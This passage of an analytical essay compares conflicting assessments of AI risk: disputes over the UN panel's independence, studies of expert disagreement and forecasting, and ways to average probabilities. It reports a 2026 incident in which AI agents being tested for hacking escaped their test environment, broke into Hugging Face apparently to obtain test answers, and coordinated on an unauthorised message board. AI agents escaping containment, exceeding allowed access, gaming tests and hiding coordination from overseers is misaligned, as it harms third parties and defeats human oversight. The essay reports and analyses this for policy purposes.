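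Tucker and colleagues' second criticism was that the panel had not shown its independence from industry and governments. It had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. It had warned that developers test their own models, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers. It also had not explained why it gave so much space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of improper influence. They asked for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and a clear account of how the panel handles minority views. They disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

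One of their questions was whether governments could alter the text, as they can when they approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. The September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval, though the panel did not present this as a reply. This is a substantial answer about governments, but it does not address members' own interests, which matter when, for example, an executive of an AI company speaks for the panel about how worried people should be.

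### One break-in and three mandates

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without a person directing the individual steps. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had apparently been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. The direct damage was therefore limited, and nobody seriously disputes that the break-in happened. But OpenAI, METR and the state of California have given quite different accounts of it, partly because each was answering a different question.

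OpenAI had to explain the Hugging Face break-in and prevent a repeat. Its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, says the models acted in ways that were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the company called the break-in a "warning shot for us and the world" and expected other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon.

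Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. One of the investigators went further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. As with Bengio's speech to the Security Council, an individual could express more urgency than a group did in a joint report.

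California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has to establish whether OpenAI broke state law. In November, the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Some reporting supports this, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes now, and it need not prove that AI threatens humanity. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. That standard suits someone who thinks wrongly holding a defendant liable is about as bad as wrongly clearing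 one.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) take a view close to California's. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, that ordinary liability is reason enough to act, and that talk of losing control shifts blame from the company to the machine. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint about the July report's definition of AI. They are right that a fault in a model does not excuse the people who trained and supervised it. But corporate negligence and misalignment can both occur, and the panel wrote that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The difference matters for urgency because companies already know how to fix poor isolation and monitoring, but nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably stay within their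 instructions.

All three parties also have interests that can lead them to understate or overstate the danger. OpenAI has reason to play the incident down, since it faces penalties, lost profits and stricter rules. It also has reason to play it up, because a dangerous model is evidently powerful, and because a problem that every company shares is less embarrassing than a mistake of its own. After the lawsuit, its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the state had singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major laboratory had identified.

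METR needs companies to give it access, which might make it less critical of them. On the other hand, its work seems more important if AI agents are dangerous. Bonta, an elected official, gains attention by confronting a famous company, and a complaint is meant to present one side. But he must also persuade a court, and his state benefits from being home to AI companies.

The same applies to people further from the event. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and called such warnings irresponsible. His company sells the chips that much of the industry depends on. Former employees who warn of extinction no longer have an employer's sales to protect, but those who left out of fear are not a representative sample of people who know the technology. Neither Huang's financial interest nor the former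 employees' self-selection shows that they are wrong.

Access to the evidence may be a better guide than motive. METR worked on OpenAI's premises and on its terms, though it stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access American transport accident investigators have. METR itself has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with deep access to the companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

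California has legal powers that METR lacks, and its investigators subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to them more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The company may have held back the rest, or it may have used a narrower definition in public. Someone with access to all the records would have to check which explanation is right.

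## What studies of expert disagreement have found

A company's full records could show how many incidents it had, but experts might still disagree about what those incidents mean for the future. Several research teams have studied such disagreements by collecting people's arguments or forecasts and looking for where they differ. Their findings give some idea of which disputes new evidence is likely to settle.

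### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series on which many scientists and technology executives have discussed AI. The study extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke down the argument for each conclusion into its premises, and a third compared their versions and produced a final one. Speakers often leave premises unstated, so the models also inferred the missing ones.

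The researchers sorted premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. They then paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and had the models check whether one person could consistently hold both. Someone can believe, for example, that AI will create more jobs than it destroys and also that lorry drivers who lose theirs will need help. On existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, 82 per cent of the pairs were real contradictions. The figure was 37 per cent for jobs and only 26 per cent for human relationships, where much of the dispute is about AI companions. (Koçak and colleagues call this last topic "S-risk", which elsewhere in writing on AI usually means a risk of suffering on a vast scale.)

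In each contradictory pair, the models looked for root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. The table compares how common each type of premise was in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement:

| | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
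| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

Definitions make up the rest. Forecasts were the root of a disagreement more than twice as often as their share of the premises would suggest, and current facts at most half as often as theirs would. The two columns for each topic would match if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often.

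This fits the disputes over employment and the pace of AI, where people accept much of the same data but predict different outcomes from it. But the comparison probably exaggerates agreement on the facts that matter, because speakers include many facts that nobody would dispute. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used the premise that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible. His opponents no doubt agree, but that doesn't bring them closer to his view of AI.

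The types also overlap. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, thinks people can manage the risk by adding safeguards as AI gradually improves. Koçak and colleagues traced the two men's disagreement to three questions. One was a forecast, about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. Another was causal, about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one. They classed the third as factual. It was about whether the pattern of people always finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance. No historical record could settle this third question, because the answer depends on which past cases resemble the future one.

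Value judgements were rarely the root of disagreements about existential risk or jobs. But most of the conclusions were not about when to act, so this finding doesn't show that values have little effect on urgency. One pair, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, did disagree about when to act. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman saw no cause for concern and Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements were causal, such as whether the gains would be widely shared. The other two were about values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms. A single pair is weak evidence, but Rudner's argument about the consequences of error is a reason to expect values to matter more in decisions about whether to act.

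About a third of the disagreements about relationships concerned values, and only a tenth concerned forecasts. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversation with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest her results but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the same good as comfort from a human one. More data on loneliness would not resolve their disagreement. There were only 65 opposed conclusions on this topic, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

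The study covers what guests of one podcast said in public, which may differ from what persuaded them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later classification of disagreements. The study can also pair a guest from 2018 with one from 2026, so some of the apparent disagreement may arise because the guests were considering very different AI.

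### Domain experts and superforecasters

Forecasts are easier to compare than arguments, and some can be scored. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields and others were superforecasters. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another.

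The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. In a 2024 follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that experts were also more worried than superforecasters about extinction from nuclear and biological causes, but that the difference was much larger for AI. Months of discussion had hardly reduced that gap.

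There are reasons to doubt both AI experts and superforecasters. The experts know the technology, but people who already think AI might be catastrophic are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that resolved within two years. In one large forecasting project, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, which makes them a poor test of judgement about the year 2100.

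By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four measures of that progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

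These four results favour the experts, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. This may be partly because experts also tended to expect faster technological change in other fields, where it did not happen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.6 million from experts. People who expect rapid change will seem to have better judgement than people who expect little when a technology takes off, and worse judgement when it stalls, but neither habit makes someone a better forecaster in general. The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other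 continuing the current trend.

The institute found essentially no correlation between a participant's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and how large a risk they saw by 2100. It had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views deserve more trust, but a minister can't settle the dispute over extinction by siding with whoever was right about 2025. The set of questions was small and only a few were about AI, so the next batch, due in 2030, may be more informative. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9 per cent and superforecasters at 1 per cent.

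### Eight weeks of argument

One explanation for the gap was that the tournament's participants had not engaged properly with the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. They published the work in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI. Participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31.

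The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. Between the start and the end, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

Even that small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Little movement is fairly normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in them reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was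 complicated.

Each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. The sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, that some people would probably survive almost anything, and that the case for extinction was mostly theoretical. The concerned group replied that humanity would survive alongside far more capable machines only if many things went right.

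A person's estimate of extinction risk can depend heavily on which outcome they treat as the default. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance of being met. If extinction requires all five, its probability is about 3 per cent. If survival requires all five, the probability of extinction is about 97 per cent. The two groups could therefore agree on how hard each problem is and still be this far apart. Both also accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, a maxim that Peppin and colleagues quoted about biological weapons. One group thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was that this species will go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

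A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if a complicated argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to overcome the poor record of such arguments. This is a reasonable point against an estimate of 25 per cent, but it is less convincing as support for 0.1 per cent, given how badly superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress the year before. Another commenter suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory, since anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why history will not repeat itself.

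Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly and could explain themselves well, and the project's funder helped find the concerned group. The gap between the 22 participants therefore doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The study is better evidence of how hard it is for people to argue one another out of a settled view.

### The search for a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the implied likelihood of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

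The most promising crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The concerned group's median probability for this was 25 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent if an organisation reached that conclusion. But for a typical pair of opponents, knowing the answer would on average close about 5 per cent of the gap, which is about one percentage point out of 23. Most of that change would come from the concerned group lowering its estimates slightly if 2030 passed without such a finding.

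The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 comes closer than any theoretical argument to the real-world demonstration that sceptics had asked for, although breaking out of a test falls well short of surviving in the wild. Other kinds of progress would hardly have changed either side's estimates of catastrophe. Asked about AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, the concerned group gave a probability of 10 per cent and the sceptics 20 per cent. Results like the 2026 solution to the network problem suggest that both forecasts were too low, but both groups had said that such an achievement would make little difference to their estimates of catastrophe. Faster economic growth in the United States, another frequent subject of debate, would have made no difference to the median member of either group.

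### The same risk at different dates

The two groups were much closer on a wider question that a participant had suggested. The question was whether AI would lead to extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | 167 to 1 |
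| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points | 5 to 1 |
| Any of the bad outcomes in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 to 1 |

The wider definition and the longer time window do different work here. Including less extreme harms brings the ratio down from 167 to 5, although the difference in percentage points grows. Extending the window from 2100 to a thousand years then reduces both. The sceptics put 12 per cent on the century after 2100 and 20 per cent on the eight centuries after that, where the concerned group put only 3 and 1 per cent. (These are medians, so they do not add up exactly.)

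Both groups also thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that physical tasks, a long tail of difficult jobs and decisions not to deploy AI would delay its power over the world. Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about when it will become dangerous. This affects urgency, because someone who expects most of the danger after 2100 can leave much of the work of reducing it to people who will know more.

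Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over a thousand years, so the agreement on 30 to 40 per cent may mean only that both groups found the question impossible to answer and chose a middling number. Many participants said they had little confidence in their long-range estimates.

Some sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance. The sceptics' median estimate for an event on that scale by 2100 was 1 per cent and the concerned group's was 32 per cent, so by this sceptic's standard both estimates would justify the same response.

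### Why one result moves people differently

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if the claim is false).

In a hypothetical case, Tom and Nadia both think there is a 50 per cent chance that chatbots greatly help beginners in a laboratory. A trial then finds no significant difference between people with a chatbot and people without one. Both would expect that result 90 per cent of the time if chatbots were not much help. But Tom thinks the trial was big enough to detect a large benefit nearly every time, while Nadia thinks it was so small that it would usually miss one.

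| | Tom | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the trial | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of this result if chatbots help greatly | 18% | 72% |
| Chance of this result if they do not | 90% | 90% |
| New odds | 1 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Probability after the trial | 17% | 44% |

Tom and Nadia agreed before the trial and disagree after it, though both have reasoned correctly from what they believe. They should settle the statistical question of how often a trial of that size would miss a real benefit.

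People who start with different estimates of a risk can also keep disagreeing even when they agree completely about the evidence. Suppose a discovery multiplies the odds of some danger by five. A person who began at 50 per cent moves to 83 per cent, and a person who began at 1 per cent moves to about 5 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to about 79. A typical pair in the adversarial collaboration began about 23 points apart. Their gap would likewise grow, to about 30 points, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but would shrink to about 19 if it did not.

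The same evidence can move people's estimates in opposite directions. One question concerned two separate events before 2030 in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people. If that happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from about 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. The median concerned participant would put it at 17 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if no such events occurred. Sceptics would be learning that AI can do serious harm. Concerned participants already believed that, and some presumably thought early disasters would frighten governments into acting in time.

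However, these conditional estimates are fragile. When members of the concerned group spent only about ten minutes on a version of the same question, their median answer was 37 per cent rather than 17. Even when they had an hour to think, their individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent.

### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

Researchers used Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of beginners to observe people receiving real evidence. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known. They questioned 65 of the 77 again three months later, after giving them the results.

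Most had overestimated how well the beginners would do, and especially how much AI would help them:

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Superforecasters were the most accurate, as they had been on green hydrogen, because they expected less to happen.

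Both surveys also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both times, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

The forecasters' small response to such a surprising result may be sensible. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a real benefit. It also tested beginners, who account for only about a quarter of today's risk from lone attackers by Righetti's figures, and it had no bearing on laboratory accidents or state programmes. The forecasters still treated the trial as relevant. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7 per cent.

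Their estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range, and Parry and colleagues report a notably narrower range in the second. But the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so either could have caused the narrowing. People often move towards the middle of a group's estimates once they know it, even if they have learned nothing new about the subject. To separate the two effects, researchers could give everyone the trial's results but show the other forecasts only to a randomly chosen half.

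### Do people change their minds as they said they would?

An earlier survey allows a rough check of whether people respond to evidence as they predict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI were to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

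Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to do this, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Anyone who accepted the experts' conditional estimate should then have put the risk at about 1.5 per cent. Yet the median estimate was still 0.3 per cent when Parry and colleagues began their survey later that year.

The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different participants, some of whom may not have known about o3's score, and AI companies had meanwhile added safeguards to several models. In the earlier survey, the median expert thought strong safeguards could bring the risk most of the way back down. That expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at only 0.4 per cent if companies also secured their models and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. Still,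 nobody seems to have raised their estimate fivefold, which is a reason to be cautious about what people say would change their minds.

Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration made the opposite error. They often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered those estimates because governments had started to take an interest. People seem to be poor at predicting which evidence will change their minds, sometimes expecting too much change and sometimes too little.

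### When shared evidence narrows a gap

Evidence can bring two people's views closer only if they expected different results. The laboratory trial met this condition because the median virologist expected 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed, while the median superforecaster expected 16 per cent. The next few years may not narrow the larger dispute about AI, because supporters of *AI 2027* and of AI as a normal technology expected much the same until about 2029, and the sceptics place most of the risk after 2100.

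The two sides also have to agree on what a result would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how a year of world economic growth above 15 per cent, several times the usual rate, would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten participants thought it would be a bad sign, because such powerful AI could become dangerous. Eight thought it would be a good sign, because it would suggest that people were keeping powerful AI under control. Four saw no connection. More data on growth would leave these participants at least as divided as before.

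The two groups also differed in whose judgement they trusted. The concerned group said it would be greatly reassured if several leading AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the danger, but the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate. Sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters became worried. A statement signed by eminent people on one side may therefore persuade mainly those who already trust them, while a test that both sides helped to design has a better chance of persuading the rest.

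## Putting conflicting assessments on common terms and combining them

A minister usually can't wait for opponents to design a test together, and has to work with the assessments that already exist. Before deciding whom to believe, she can find out how far they really conflict. One way to do this has four steps:

1. Restate each assessment in the same eight fields: AI systems, harm, counterfactual baseline, threat actor, time window, assumed mitigation, date of evidence and standard of proof. Record any field that the assessors left open.
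2. Go through the fields and set aside each difference that exists only because the assessors were answering different questions.
3. Convert the remaining numbers to the same harm and the same period, where that is possible.
4. Combine only estimates that answer the same question, and keep the reasons for each one next to the result.

### The two biology reports side by side

The National Academies found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, while Brent and McKelvey concluded that chatbots could already guide someone to a biological weapon. In the table, a difference "vanishes" if both reports could be right about that field.

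| Field | National Academies | Brent and McKelvey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Biological design tools, not general chatbots | Three general chatbots | Vanishes |
| Harm | Designing toxins and new or modified pathogens | Making a known virus | Vanishes |
| Baseline | The same work without AI design tools | No comparison group | Remains |
| Threat actor | None in particular | A motivated person, trained or not | Vanishes |
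| Time window | The present, with triggers for reassessment | The present | Vanishes |
| Assumed mitigation | None fixed, but screening of DNA orders is a checkpoint | Existing safeguards, which users can get round | Remains |
| Date of evidence | 2024 | 2024 | None |
| Standard of proof | Abilities shown in research, and data to train them | Accurate guidance in conversation | Remains |

The reports use evidence from the same dates, even though Brent and McKelvey's final version came out nine months later. The difference between the reports therefore doesn't suggest that AI became more dangerous in between.

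The difference over mitigation is easy to miss. Brent and McKelvey's test case starts from synthetic DNA bought from a commercial supplier. The National Academies call the screening of these orders an important checkpoint, but found that existing tools can design toxins that may evade it. If suppliers reliably refused to make poliovirus DNA, a chatbot's accurate instructions would not be enough to produce the virus. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey put little faith in the chatbots' own safeguards because a user can invent an innocent reason for asking. A minister who trusts the suppliers' screening can accept Brent and McKelvey's findings about chatbots and still feel less urgency than they do.

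The missing baseline is a gap in the evidence, which the minister can fill only with an uplift trial such as Hong and colleagues'.

The two standards of proof led to different advice. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which US agencies watch for particular datasets and abilities and reassess the risk when one appears. For example, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the agencies would test whether AI models could use those links to design a more harmful virus. Brent and McKelvey, by contrast, feared that improved benchmarks might still come too late. Part of this difference comes from the kinds of AI system they considered. Developers of design tools need large biological datasets, so a new dataset gives some warning. General chatbots learn from ordinary text, and nobody would see a comparable signal before one became good at explaining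 laboratory work.

One direct conflict remains, over physical production, and its size depends on which part of the Academies' report the minister reads. The committee wrote in the body that biological AI models do not affect this bottleneck, but in the summary it wrote only that AI-enabled tools "do not necessarily reduce" it. The summary's wording is much easier to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey.

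The minister now has one answer about design tools and another about chatbots. Shorter statements can be sorted the same way. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, quotes the biochemist Jennifer Doudna as saying in June 2026, "I'm not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea." Her statement is relevant to the design of new organisms, but barely relevant to whether a chatbot can explain published work. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents that use biological tools would need its own column.

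### Numbers that only look comparable

Righetti put today's chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15 per cent a year. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. Both figures cover one year, but they measure different events. The experts' figure should be higher because it was not limited to lone attackers, and lower because it counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while Righetti counted those with more than 10,000. The average of the two, 0.225 per cent, would therefore not be the probability of any defined event. The minister could ask Righetti what share of his epidemics would pass 100,000 deaths, but she should keep the figures separate until she has an answer.

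The two groups in the adversarial collaboration run by Rosenberg and colleagues answered the same question, about the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's final median was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The groups were the same size, so it is reasonable to start by weighting them equally.

### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average of the probabilities:

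(20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 = 10.06%.

The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. To combine two estimates, an analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the square root (or the *n*th root for *n* estimates) and converts the result back to a probability. The concerned group's odds are 1 to 4 and the sceptics' are about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 57.7, so the combined odds are about 1 to 57.7, a probability of 1.7 per cent.

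The same two medians therefore give a risk of about 10 per cent or about 1.7 per cent. Changing the estimates shows where the difference comes from:

| One estimate | Other estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.012% | 10.01% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.06% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 20% | 30% | 29% |

If the sceptics had given a figure ten times lower, the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed, because it is close to half of the concerned group's estimate when the other estimate is tiny. The geometric mean would have fallen by about two-thirds. When the estimates are fairly close, as in the last row, the choice of method makes little difference.

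The arithmetic mean is correct if one group has the right probability, the other adds no information, and the minister has no idea which is which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post defending this method, points out that expected losses depend directly on probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion. The expected loss is £200 billion if the concerned group is right and £1.2 billion if the sceptics are. If the minister thinks each group equally likely to be right, her expected loss is about £101 billion, which matches the arithmetic mean probability of 10.06 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds would give only £17 billion.

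The geometric mean suits a minister who thinks both groups are partly right about the same evidence, and who takes a very low estimate as seriously as a high one. It also gives the same result whether she averages before or after the estimates are revised using Bayes' theorem. If a discovery multiplies both groups' odds of catastrophe by five, the geometric mean rises to 8 per cent either way. The arithmetic mean gives 36 per cent if she averages first, but 28 per cent if the groups revise first. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that 36 per cent is right, because the concerned group thought the danger more likely, must therefore have thought the discovery more likely, and so deserves more weight once the discovery is made. Giving it the extra weight that Bayes' theorem implies produces exactly 36 per cent.

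Both methods can give badly wrong results. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds has the opposite weakness, because a single estimate of zero makes the whole result zero. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave an estimate of zero for the world ending in 2030, so including him would make the result zero whatever the others said. The geometric mean can also produce probabilities that don't add up. Suppose a virus escaped from one of three laboratories, and three investigators each suspect a different one, giving it 50 per cent and the others 25 per cent each. The geometric mean gives each laboratory 32.5 per cent, for a total of about 97 per cent when it should be 100. An analyst can scale the figures up to 100, but then the answer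 for one laboratory depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

Neither average is suitable when experts have independent evidence. If two experts each start at 50 per cent, and independent experiments lower each estimate to 25 per cent, the combined evidence supports 10 per cent, which is lower than either estimate. The participants in the adversarial collaboration shared much of their evidence, so averaging their estimates is more reasonable.

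Track records slightly favour the geometric mean. In comments on the same post, one reader reported that averages of this kind had consistently beaten the arithmetic mean on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. But those questions had known outcomes, so they can't show which method is better for a question about 2100 on which answers differ by a factor of 167.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means can decide a policy. A government that would fund a safeguard only if the risk exceeded 5 per cent would fund it if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used the geometric mean. Its advisers should therefore choose the method, and explain why, before they see the results. I would lean towards the arithmetic mean for a minister who can't tell which group is right, because it was designed for a similar situation.

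### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights are only a starting point, since some experts judge better than others. The best-known method for measuring how well they judge is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Analysts ask each expert about quantities whose true values the expert doesn't know but the analysts do, or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, below the middle value half of the time and above the high value 5 per cent of the time.

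Suppose two experts, Vera and Milan, each answer 20 such questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true value below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure. Vera's results are 1, 10, 8 and 1. Milan's are 6, 4, 4 and 6, so his ranges were much too narrow. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Vera scores 0.97 and Milan about one in 700,000.

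The analysts multiply this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, as Milan's would here, get no weight, however eminent they are. The analysts then take a weighted arithmetic mean of the remaining experts' answers to the question of interest.

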